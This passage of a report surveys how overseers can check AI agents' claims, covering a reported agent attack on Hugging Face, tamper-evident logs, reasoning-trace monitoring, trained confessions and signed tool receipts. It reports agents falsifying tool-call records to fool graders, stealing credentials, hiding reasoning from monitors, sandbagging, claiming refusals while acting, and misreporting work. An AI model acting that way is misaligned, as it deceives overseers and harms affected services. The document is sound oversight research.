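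In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents had falsified tool calls, so the record differed from what had happened. In one case, the transcript shows a command that should have returned "REAL" but appears to have returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests like this one and easy to recognise. Their automated search missed some falsified calls they knew about from other evidence, so they think the true share is somewhat higher.

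They found no agent that had falsified many calls to achieve a larger goal, and none that had succeeded in changing earlier entries. They couldn't rule out either, because the most successful tampering would leave the least trace. They argue that agents were unlikely to have gone from crude tests to perfect concealment without leaving some intermediate cases. This argument is good when applied to a short period of rapid experiment, but it would be weaker if an agent had learned the method elsewhere.

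Nearly all these transcripts came from agents that used the message board where the method was circulating, so the 7% is not a general rate of false logs. Even at that rate, a log would have considerable value as evidence. Suppose 7% of false claims had a matching falsified entry and every true claim had a genuine one. A matching entry would then have a likelihood ratio of 1/0.07, or about 14, and would raise the probability that a claim is true from 47% to 93%. The danger is that the falsified entries would be concentrated in the runs where the agent had most to hide.

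### Selection, gaps and missing times

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more. Its staff had assembled them by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how much this set covered, Wijk and colleagues tried to trace a random sample of messages to the agents that wrote them. They concluded that most of the relevant activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that they had about 30% of it.

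OpenAI then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set. This time it used a simple search for agents that had interacted with the message board. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that sent them, and only one message had no agent they could identify. They discovered the falsified tool calls on this third visit, using the larger set and a new search for tampering. If they had stopped after the two days originally planned, their report would not have mentioned the falsified calls.

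Most of the transcripts in the larger set still lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some were missing a stretch from when the agent's environment reset, and others seemed to end too early. Wijk and colleagues estimate that the transcripts include slightly more than 90% of what these agents did on the board. That is enough to establish that hundreds of agents joined the attack, but not to rule out that a particular agent did something.

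The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run but none for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times of the actions in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from their neighbours. The median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. Errors may be larger where known times are sparse, but the test could not measure this well.

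Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack had used the same model. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages and made errors that the investigators took some time to notice. One agent overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One described a disguised attempt to change Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. The investigators spot-checked the work but couldn't rule out that the model had deliberately misled them.

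### OpenAI's account and METR's

In its own technical report, published the same day, OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, but says that none of the attempts it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". Wijk and colleagues found falsified output in transcripts that OpenAI had given them.

Both statements could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read a different record from the one the investigators received, or if OpenAI had not seen the falsified calls. OpenAI doesn't explain in its report which record it means. Wijk and colleagues assumed that a grader would have read transcripts like theirs. They did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had not agreed to check its claims. The 96 identified cases of agents altering their transcripts are stronger evidence than a general denial that it happened.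 According to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool automated graders, with little sign that they wanted to deceive human reviewers.

The reports also differ on a smaller fact, the number of working Hugging Face credentials that an agent found on July 10. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two. But their times match closely. OpenAI puts the discovery at 09:41, and the investigators' reconstruction puts it at about 09:40. For the first command that an agent ran on Hugging Face's servers the next day, OpenAI gives 16:07 and the reconstruction gives around 16:00. This partly supports the reconstruction, although OpenAI drew on the investigators' work for its report, so the two timelines may not be fully independent.

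Hugging Face had better independent evidence. It had detected the intrusion itself and analysed a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 20 about credentials that OpenAI's agents had taken, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials. Its investigation had also found the address of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had traced to its agents. Like the telephone and airline records in *Opper*, this evidence came from a source that the suspect had not prepared. Hugging Face also used AI agents to analyse its log, so its interpretation could contain similar errors, but the matching credentials and addresses do not depend on that interpretation.

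Forlini (2026) notes in the Fortune article *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face published code and evidence from its systems, whereas OpenAI's report is almost all text and omits the exact prompt. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the METR and Redwood report, though the investigators say they noted anything important that it removed.

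### Five conditions for a trustworthy log

An overseer should treat a log as a second source only if the agent cannot control the program that writes it or obtain the passwords that protect the log. Storing the log on another computer is not enough if the agent can still control the program that writes it. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors in the company's security monitoring tool, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

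The log must be complete for the period and systems that a claim covers, especially if the agent claims that it did not do something. The logging program can number its entries so that a missing one is obvious. It should also record every restart, because otherwise an overseer who sees a gap in activity can't tell whether the agent was idle or the log had stopped.

Each log entry needs a time from a clock that the agent can't set. If an agent edits the code and runs the tests within ten seconds, times reconstructed with a typical error of 12 seconds could not show which came first. Numbering the entries would show the order, but an overseer also needs accurate times to compare the log with records from other systems, such as the database.

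Any later change to the log should be detectable. Otherwise, even an accurate entry from March is weak evidence in May, because an engineer or an agent may have had two months to edit it.

Finally, someone other than the party the log might embarrass should hold a copy. Fujitsu and the Post Office had Horizon's records, and OpenAI chose which transcripts its investigators saw. Who might be embarrassed depends on the dispute. If a manager wants to check an agent's work, a copy outside the team that runs the agent may be enough. If a customer accuses the company of losing her data, the company itself has a reason to alter or withhold the log. Sending full logs to an outsider is expensive and can expose private data, but an outsider can detect changes without seeing the contents.

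### Hash chains and signatures

A hash function turns any piece of data into a short number, called a hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and even a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, the logging program calculates the hash of each new entry together with the hash of the entry before it:

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, entryᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, hᵢ is the hash stored with entry i, and hᵢ₋₁ is the previous hash. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier entry.

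In a toy version, each log entry has a number and the hash starts at 0. Each new hash is the remainder when 31 times the previous hash, plus the entry's number, is divided by 997. Suppose someone later edits the log so that a failed backup appears successful.

| Entry | Its number | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup failed, later changed to "succeeded" | 120, later 121 | 120 | 121 |
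| Migration ran | 455 | 187 | 218 |
| Tests passed | 310 | 125 | 89 |

The last hash has changed from 125 to 89, although nobody touched the last entry. An auditor who wrote down 125 on the day of the migration can recalculate the chain and see that somebody has altered the log, even without having read it before. Anyone could find a forgery that produces the same final hash with this toy function, so real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

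A hash chain doesn't protect against forgery if the only copy of the hashes is in the log. A forger who can change an entry can also recompute its hash and every later one, which makes the altered log consistent. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid chain. The logging program should regularly send its latest hash and entry number to an outside party, perhaps every minute. A forger could still rewrite anything logged after the last hash was sent, so a shorter interval leaves less of the log at risk.

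A digital signature shows who approved a hash. The logging program keeps a private key secret and gives a matching public key to anyone who might check the log. It uses the private key to calculate a signature from the latest hash. A checker recalculates the hash from the log, then uses the public key to test whether the signature matches that hash. Without the private key, nobody can produce a signature that passes. If the program also switches to a new key every hour and destroys the old one, a thief who steals today's key can't sign a false version of yesterday's log.

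A signed tool-use log counts as a second source only if the agent never holds the signing key. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack began signing their own messages after problems with impersonation, and 19 of them had shared public keys by July 13. Their signatures could show which agent had sent a message, but an agent can also sign a false message.

The same limitation applies to a company's log. If an agent falsifies a tool call before the logging program records it, the program will chain and sign the false entry like any other. Hash chains and signatures would have exposed changes to earlier entries, which Wijk and colleagues did not find, but not the falsified calls in the 96 transcripts. To prevent such falsification, a company has to deny the agent access to the program that observes its actions.

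### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs are meant to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The provider must also give regulators access to its logs on a reasoned request.

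These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027 for the uses the Act lists, including recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

The Act lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. The logging articles don't require hash chains, signatures or an outside custodian for any system, so a provider could meet them with a log that its own engineers can edit.

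An agent that migrates an ordinary customer database would not normally count as high-risk, so its owner can decide how long to keep the log. Six months would be a more sensible minimum than Claude Code's default of 30 days.

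## Reasoning traces and trained confessions

A trustworthy log can show that an agent deleted a table but seldom shows why. Overseers may look for the reason in other things the same model wrote, such as its reasoning trace or a confession it later produced on request. Under the rule against self-corroboration, neither counts as support for the final report. The rule is right for honest mistakes, because the trace and the confession will probably repeat them. But either one can also contradict the report, and a contradiction is worth investigating even though both statements come from the same model.

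### What a reasoning trace can reveal

An agent writes its reasoning before or during an action, when it has no finished work to defend. For much the same reason, American courts are more willing to rely on what a defendant said before an alleged crime than on what the defendant said afterward.

Hard tasks may also require a model to reason in text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can do only a limited amount of computation for each, so it solves longer problems by writing down intermediate steps and building on them. If covering up a failed backup takes several steps of planning, some of that planning should appear in the trace.

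*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), a study of agents that cheated on programming tasks, compared the agents' reasoning with what they told the user. Two models judged each episode, and a finding counted only if both made it. Nearly every agent that cheated had recognised in its reasoning that its code conflicted with the specification, but models varied widely in how much they then disclosed. Many partial disclosures used neutral terms. For example, an agent might mention a "compatibility value" in its code without admitting that the value broke the specification.

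An agent running Qwen3.7-Plus edited a test that wrongly expected three words in "hello world". It reasoned that a human auditor "should understand that the fix was necessary", but never submitted a report. A log would show the edit, and its reasoning trace also shows how the agent justified it.

Developers use other models as monitors to search an agent's work for signs of misbehaviour. In tests for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), monitors that could read the agent's reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only its actions and outputs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI has said its trace monitoring would probably have caught the July attack on Hugging Face if the monitoring had been running.

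Anthropic and OpenAI don't give customers the raw traces, so most companies can't run such a monitor themselves and depend on the developer to read the traces. OpenAI now monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, with a system that has access to the reasoning as well as the actions.

### Hints that models used without mentioning them

A reasoning trace can help corroborate an agent's report only if it includes what influenced the model. Chen and colleagues tested this in 2025 by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model changes its answer after seeing a hint but its trace never mentions the hint, the trace has left out a cause of the answer. They found such omissions in reasoning models. *Thought Branches* (2025) notes that findings of this kind have raised doubts about monitoring traces at all.

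Later studies measured how much more the trace reveals than the answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on questions with misleading hints and found 10,506 cases in which a model followed the hint to a wrong answer. In more than half of these cases, the answer didn't mention the hint. An overseer who read both the trace and the answer would have found no acknowledgement of the hint in 11.8% of cases.

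The models differed greatly. Step-3.5-Flash mentioned the hint in its trace but not in its answer in 94.7% of cases, compared with 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B. *Lie to Me* (2026) similarly found that GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93% of its traces but none of its answers. That study counted keywords, so its percentages are rough.

A short answer to a quiz question doesn't normally list everything that influenced it, so these answers weren't overclaims just because they left an influence out. They show that a trace can contain information missing from the final message, but not how often a trace would reveal that an agent skipped a backup.

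*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted passages into models' reasoning that told them to leave out something the user would expect, and gave a reason. One passage told the model to avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had co-opted his name. The passages changed what the models wrote, but the models wouldn't acknowledge this. An overseer who asks an agent why it left something out may therefore get an explanation that omits the real cause.

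*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found failures even on tasks the model could not do without written reasoning, where some researchers had hoped traces would be more reliable. It studied only harmless behaviours, in models with at most 31 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about dangerous behaviour in the largest models. Its scoring method also allowed a model to get a perfect score by naming every possible influence, although an overseer would learn little from such a trace.

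Davies and Bearman describe three ways in which a readable trace can mislead. A model may settle on an answer and then write a plausible argument for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more text, although the words don't reflect that computation. Some models can also hide their real reasoning in a trace that looks ordinary, so monitors miss it. Hint tests can expose an argument written after the fact. Researchers test whether the words matter by altering part of the trace and checking whether performance changes.

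### What recent system cards report

OpenAI found that monitors could infer less from GPT-6 Astra's reasoning than from that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors answered questions about what the model had done, such as whether a hint had changed its answer. They scored higher the more often they detected a behavior that had occurred and ruled out one that hadn't, so they couldn't do well by flagging everything.

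Most of the decline came from shorter traces, some of them nearly empty. The gap largely closed when Astra wrote more, but it remained in two of the tests. In one, adding a patient's opinion to a health question shifted Astra's answers, but the reason in its trace looked independent of the patient. In a coding test, Astra often described a forbidden workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol was more likely to say it was bypassing the rule.

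The argument that hard tasks require written reasoning is also weaker for Astra. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the tasks it can complete without written reasoning may be about ten times as long as before, measured by how long they would take a person.

Yet Astra's final reports were more honest than Sol's. On coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading reports, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to say so ten times as often. An overseer of Astra therefore gets a more honest report but has a poorer trace to check it against.

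The next version lost some of that improvement. According to OpenAI's November system card, as relayed in Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left known obstacles out of their reports. The new Astra's reasoning traces were also less dependable in some monitoring tests.

Other developers report similar concerns. Google DeepMind says the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon is "more challenging" to monitor than its past models' reasoning, though still legible. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its automated audits, but less of it in more powerful models. Davies and Bearman reviewed the three companies' disclosures up to mid-October 2026 and found that the companies use different tests and measures, so nobody can reliably rank their models.

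OpenAI also measured how well models can control their own traces by asking them to follow instructions about their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain keywords. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. A model that can follow such instructions doesn't necessarily hide anything. But the comparison with statements made before a crime assumes that the speaker isn't preparing for an investigation, and a model that expects a monitor and can control its trace may be preparing for one.

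Training can make this worse. If a developer penalises a model for writing about cheating, the model may learn to keep cheating without writing about it. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure of this kind on Astra's traces, yet the model's control over them grew during training, and OpenAI doesn't know why. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites a case at Anthropic in which training pressure did reach a model's reasoning.

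### How OpenAI trains a confession

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) proposes asking a model for a second statement, called a confession, and rewarding that statement only for honesty. In tests on a version of GPT-5 Thinking, a system message prompts the model for a confession after it has answered the user. The model then lists the explicit and implicit instructions it should have followed, analyses whether it followed each one, and describes any uncertainties or difficult judgements.

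One reward model scores the answer on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and style. Another scores the confession on whether it covers all the instructions, accurately analyses compliance with them and mentions uncertainties. The confession's score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and then admits it can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for the admission.

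In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, it admitted failing to meet the requirement.

OpenAI reports a false negative rate of 4.4% across tests designed to induce misbehaviour. It defines a false negative as the model breaking its instructions and then not confessing, which appears to make the figure a share of all runs. If so, the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed depends on how often the model misbehaved. It would be 8.8% if the model misbehaved in half the runs, and 44% if it misbehaved in a tenth of them.

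OpenAI also trained a model with a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge with its answers but not with its confessions, and it eventually admitted nearly all its failures. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by comparing the rewards. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more on average. In the confession, denying the cheating might also have a 50% chance of fooling the judge, but the model can instead show exactly how it cheated. Confessing then earns more on average if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time.

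The argument is convincing for faults that are easy to demonstrate, such as a wrong word count, but weaker when the judge can't recognise a false denial. To verify a report that nothing went wrong, the judge has to check the whole job, which is as hard as judging the original work. A model that can predict which false denials the judge will accept could get as much reward for denying a fault as for admitting it.

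Nearly all the confessions that failed in OpenAI's tests came from confusion, either because the instructions were ambiguous or because the model didn't realise it had made a mistake. This is reassuring about deliberate lies, but it limits what a confession can add to a report. An agent that wrongly believes it made a backup won't confess that the backup is missing.

### Later tests of self-reporting

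Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to confess that its actions had made it fail a particular objective. Training changed little when the model had not misbehaved, since even before training it mostly denied the fault or didn't mention it.

The results got worse in a test of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly), in which the model had seen a warning that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but didn't say it had done so to stay below the limit. The judge counted most of these responses as failures to confess, though Barak and colleagues consider them borderline.

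Barak and colleagues also gave monitors the confession alongside the trace or instead of it. In many cases the confession alone was less useful than the trace, partly because several tests checked whether a hint had influenced the model, while the model had learned to confess to breaking instructions. A trace can also reveal a problem that nobody asked about. But confessions worked even when the model wrote no reasoning, which could matter more if traces keep getting shorter.

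A company shouldn't rely on its agents to confess voluntarily. In *Monitorability Disposition in Large Reasoning Models*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) gave models tools for reporting their own misbehaviour as it happened. When use of the tools was optional, models reported themselves in only about 16% of the cases that warranted it. They never reported high-severity misbehaviour, even under more pressure to use the tools. They also tended to choose the monitor that seemed least strict.

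OpenAI's method trains the same model that does the work, so the honesty training could in principle affect the model's other abilities. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting an honest "persona" in a small set of added parameters, which are switched off while the model does its main task. But the persona still relies on the same model, so it may share a misunderstanding that caused the original error.

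### When honesty depends on the grader

Confession training assumes that rewarding honesty makes a model honest, but it could instead teach the model to say whatever it thinks the judge wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this motive in OpenAI's o3, using versions saved early and late in a training run without safety training.

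Højmark and colleagues trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing a task by any means and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed those preferences. The researchers did not put the claims in the prompt, because a capable model might doubt them or recognise a test.

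Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to complete its coding task. The table shows how often the copies broke this promise in about 300 runs per condition.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In a second test, the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early version and large for the late version.

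This is partly encouraging for confessions, because the late version kept its promise in 91% of runs when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A model that expects a reward for confessing may therefore confess reliably. But its honesty would then depend on its beliefs about the judge, and it might stop confessing if it came to think that the judge preferred a clean record or couldn't recognise a false denial. Højmark and colleagues didn't test confessions, and released models have had safety training, so the same percentages may not apply.

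A developer can't rely on traces alone to detect when a model is trying to please a grader. In one trace, the late version called its plan "explicit deception" and then carried it out. But across a set of tests for this behavior, the two versions wrote about graders in 30–32% of runs and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of runs the model acted to please the grader without writing about it.

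A company's best protection is to check a random sample of confessions, including those that report no fault, against records the model can't alter. If the developer uses such checks in training, a false denial also becomes less likely to earn a reward.

### Admissions, denials and silence

People tend to believe an admission because it goes against the speaker's interests. This reasoning applies to admissions in an agent's ordinary final report if training has rewarded the appearance of success. It doesn't apply to a confession under OpenAI's method, which deliberately removes the penalty for confessing. A rewarded confession is credible only to the extent that the judge can reject false ones.

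OverclaimBench allows a rough comparison between admissions of a gap and claims of completeness in ordinary reports. Agents admitted a gap in 19.6% of incomplete reviews, but nobody counted false admissions in complete ones. If agents had made false admissions in 5% of complete reviews, an admission would have a likelihood ratio of 3.9, compared with about 1.9 at best for a claim of completeness. The claim would be stronger evidence than the admission only if the false admission rate were above about 10%, which seems unlikely when nobody has suggested a fault to the agents.

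Heaton's exercise with ChatGPT suggests that an accusation makes an admission less credible. GPT-5.6-Sol accepted so many of Mao and colleagues' false accusations that it can be at most about 2.4 times as likely to admit something it did as something it didn't do. An unprompted admission deserves more credit than a claim of success, but one that follows an accusation may deserve hardly any more.

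Penalising models based on their self-reports may also produce false alarms. In *HACKTRACE* (2026), researchers trained models to write code while penalising them according to a self-report score for cheating. After long training, honest runs that passed their tests had an average score of 0.37, compared with 0.01 from a detector trained on the models' behaviour. OpenAI's method may avoid this problem because it doesn't penalise admissions, but a company that ranked its agents by how often they confessed would bring the penalty back.

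Denials are weaker evidence than admissions. In tests by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, and when questioned afterwards it sometimes repeated the false claim or withheld a correction. An overseer who asks "are you sure?" and gets a yes shouldn't count that answer as independent corroboration.

A trained confession that reports no fault is slightly stronger evidence. If an agent misbehaves in 20% of all runs, misbehaves without confessing in 4.4% of all runs, and never confesses falsely, then 5.2% of the runs without a confession (4.4/84.4) contain misbehaviour. That could justify checking those runs less often, but not leaving them unchecked, because the remaining faults would mostly be ones the model failed to detect.

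### Leads and evidence of motive

An overseer should treat an incriminating trace or confession as a lead to investigate. Suppose an agent reports that it backed up the database, but its trace includes the sentence "The backup timed out, but yesterday's copy should be enough." An engineer can look for the new backup file within minutes. If the file is missing, that is evidence against the report, and it would be equally strong without the trace. If the file is there and restores properly, the company has lost only the time spent checking.

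Traces are more important as evidence of motive, because outside records seldom show what an agent was trying to do. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated security exercises where the model often asked the user's permission before continuing. In 27% of cases it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. In some runs the trace showed that Astra had recognised the replies as automated, which makes a misunderstanding much less likely than it could appear from the log alone.

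The agent's motive can change what the company does next. If it deleted a table because two names looked alike, renaming one of them may be enough. If it deleted the table to make a failing test pass, someone should review the other tests it has passed since.

Even in a reasoning trace, an innocent explanation deserves less weight than an incriminating one. Davies and Bearman warn that biased reasoning can mislead a monitor even when the agent isn't trying to deceive. An agent that writes "the user would surely want this" may have persuaded itself to take an action nobody authorised, and the sentence is not evidence of what the user wanted.

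When something has gone wrong, an engineer should save any available trace before questioning the agent, then ask for a confession before showing it any error messages that could bias its answer.

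## Evidence a deployment can supply from outside the agent

A reasoning trace that mentions a failed backup is only a lead until an engineer can check it against something the agent did not write. A company can arrange for such evidence before the agent starts work, using ten main sources, each better suited to some claims than others.

| Source | Claims it can support | Who could alter it | What it misses | Cost |
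|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-state check | Outcome claims, and non-action claims if it covers everything | Anyone who can write to the system or edit the check | Reads, and changes that someone later reversed | Writing the check and saving the starting state |
| Clean re-run of tests | "All tests pass" | Anyone who can edit the tests | Faults that no test covers | Computing time |
| Outside service's record | Actions on that service | The service, or an agent whose login can delete entries | Actions anywhere else | Little, if the record already exists |
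| Signed tool receipts | Action claims | Whoever holds the signing key | Actions that bypass the signed tools | Milliseconds per call, plus storage |
| Operating-system and network records | Action and non-action claims about one machine | Administrators, or an agent with their rights | The purpose of an action, and the content of encrypted traffic | Storage and expert time |
| Hardware attestation | Which software was running | Someone who breaks the chip's protection | False input to genuine software | Special hardware and setup |
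| Planted items | "I reviewed everything" | Anyone who knows where they are | The quality of the rest of the review | Making them and removing them |
| Second model | Many claims, weakly | The agent, through text the model reads | Errors that both models share | Another model's fees |
| Readings of internal activity | Whether a statement was sincere | The developer, through training | Honest mistakes | Access to the model's internals |
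| Human spot check | Most claims that left a record | The person checking | Small errors in long records | Minutes to hours of skilled time |

### Checks written before the run

An end-state check works best if someone writes it before the run, because a check written afterwards tends to cover only what the agent reported. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a test of agents on business software, compares every table before and after a task. Each task has a list of required changes, and an agent that makes any other change fails, even if it completed the task.

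A check that looked only for the requested result would miss unauthorised changes that an agent makes during ordinary work, which *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) calls "collateral damage". To detect them, somebody has to specify which records and fields the agent may change and whether it may notify anyone. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) applies this approach to 507 business cases, rejecting any result with duplicate records or changes to unrelated ones. It also checks requirements that can't be verified from a database, such as whether the agent explained a refund to the customer.

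End-state checks can also expose an agent's false claim that it didn't act. Khurdi (2026), in *No Task Fails Every Time*, compared database states across 2,128 runs by nine models. In one task, the agent needed a board's approval before advancing a change request. Agents from one model family advanced it anyway while saying they had refused. Transcript-based grading counted those runs as safe refusals, and only the database comparison exposed the damage.

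Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave small open-weight models tasks on nine kinds of database and compared the agents' reports with the measured changes. Agents caused damage in 739 of the main runs but wrote no report in 123 of them, usually because they ran out of turns. At least 26 of the 616 reports they did write missed or denied the damage. The true number may be higher, because the researchers reread only the 49 reports that an automatic check had flagged. That check looked for the names of changed objects, and 23 of its flags were false alarms, including some on reports that correctly named a dropped table and then said that another was untouched.

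A clean re-run of the tests needs similar preparation. The company should start a new machine, fetch the exact version it intends to release, and use the test files as they stood before the agent began. Otherwise the result could depend on a test the agent edited, or on a stray file like the ones Yang and colleagues planted. Checking when a file last changed is a poor substitute, because one of the ten files that Lei and Lei examined passed that check but did not contain the announced fix.

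### Records kept by other systems

If an agent says it paid a supplier, sent an email or published code, the bank, mail server or code host will normally have its own record. Like the airline ticket in *Opper*, this record exists for another purpose, and the agent didn't write it. It confirms only what the service could observe. A mail server can record that it accepted a message but not that the attachment was the right one. The record is also weaker evidence if the agent's login can delete sent mail or rewrite a code project's history.

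Operating-system records show activity on the agent's own machine. Yang and colleagues counted their planted code as having run only if both their outside file monitor and the command history confirmed it. Network records can also show, for example, that the machine sent two gigabytes to an unfamiliar address, though encryption usually hides what it sent. Both kinds of record are bulky, and it may take an expert to tell a suspicious event from routine activity.

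### A signed receipt, field by field

Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, proposes placing a wrapper between an agent and its tools. The wrapper captures each request, passes it on and captures the result. A separate service then signs a short record of the exchange, which Gupta calls a receipt:

R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

| Field | Content for a backup command | What an auditor can do with it |
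|---|---|---|
| id | A unique identifier for this action | Match the receipt to a claim |
| tool | The name of the command-line tool | See which tool the agent called |
| args_hash | A hash of the exact command | Test whether a saved copy of the command is genuine |
| result_hash | A hash of the tool's output | Test whether a saved copy of the output is genuine |
| t | The time of the call | Check that the backup came before the migration |
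| σ | The service's digital signature | Detect any later change to the receipt |

The hashes don't reveal the command or its output, so the company has to keep copies of both. It must also protect them, since *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that receipt logs can retain sensitive content. The paper also reports a receipt's integrity separately from whether the evidence supports the claim. For example, the service will sign the output "backup complete" even if the backup file is damaged. Similarly, a receipt for running a migration script is one entry, however many tables the script changes.

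In the full design, rules and small models compare the receipts with a written list of what the agent may do. If an action looks wrong, the system can require the agent to explain it or block the agent's tools. Gupta tested the design in 150 episodes with agents of 7 to 13 billion parameters. It detected violations after 11.9 seconds on average, compared with 21.8 seconds for a rule-based log monitor. The receipts allowed a perfect reconstruction of the agent's actions in 85% of episodes, compared with 73% for the log monitor.

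These results need caution, partly because the text and table disagree. The improvement in detection time is 12.4% in the text, but the table's figures imply 45%. The false alarm rate is under 7% in the text and 9% in the table, and the time needed to stop the agent is about 6 seconds in the text and 9.2 in the table. Gupta also measured how well the system detected rule-breaking, not false reports. The claim that no action can escape detection holds only if every action passes through the wrapper, and a script can do many things without passing through it.

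Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, compared agents' statements with receipts for their tool calls, which include the number of results a tool returned and selected facts from them. If an agent reports five emails and the receipt records three, the system flags the statement. In a test with 1,200 false responses and 600 accurate ones, the system flagged 91% of the false responses and 4% of the accurate ones. It caught 94.2% of references to tool calls that had never happened and 91.3% of false claims that a search had found nothing. Checking took less than 15 milliseconds per response.

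A response that passed would have a likelihood ratio of about 11 (0.96/0.09), but Basu inserted the errors artificially, and real ones may be subtler. The system also asks the model to label the evidence for each claim, which models did 85–92% of the time. Basu writes that changing the number of results would invalidate the signature, but the published formula doesn't include that number.

In both designs, the company that runs the agent can control the signing key, so the signature offers little assurance to a customer in a dispute with that company. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that the service receiving the agent's request sign the receipt instead. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. Creating a receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time. However, Figuera acknowledges that no services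 have adopted the scheme. The scheme could support an agent's claim that it sent a particular payment, but not a claim that it sent no others, because an agent that avoids participating services leaves no receipts and a log operator could withhold receipts.

Hardware attestation has a narrower use, which is to let a customer check that a company is running the published version of its logging program. Some processors contain a secret key and can sign a hash of the software they have loaded. But the genuine program will still record a false message, and researchers have broken the protection on several such processors. Basu makes a similar point about zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove, without anyone repeating the computation, that a particular model produced an answer. The answer may still be wrong, and the proofs can take minutes per query.

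### Tracing a claim back to its evidence

A reviewer with thousands of trustworthy records still has to find the few that matter. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that lets a reviewer start from a claim and trace it back to the relevant records. The tool first saves the agent's messages, tool calls and results without interpreting them. A language model then groups these records into steps, such as a command with its output, and the steps into phases, such as inspection or validation. It also adds labelled links between them. A reviewer who selects "all tests pass" can follow a "supports" link to the test run, then open the original output.

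In one demonstration, an agent running GPT-5.5 added a route-finding function to an established software library. Its first version passed the tests. The agent then checked how the library handled missing points, added a correction and tested again. The finished code does not show these two stages, but LEDGER displayed them separately, so a reviewer could see which test covered which behaviour. In the other demonstration, a reviewer could trace a finding about air pollution back through a plot and tables to a script that had failed and needed repair.

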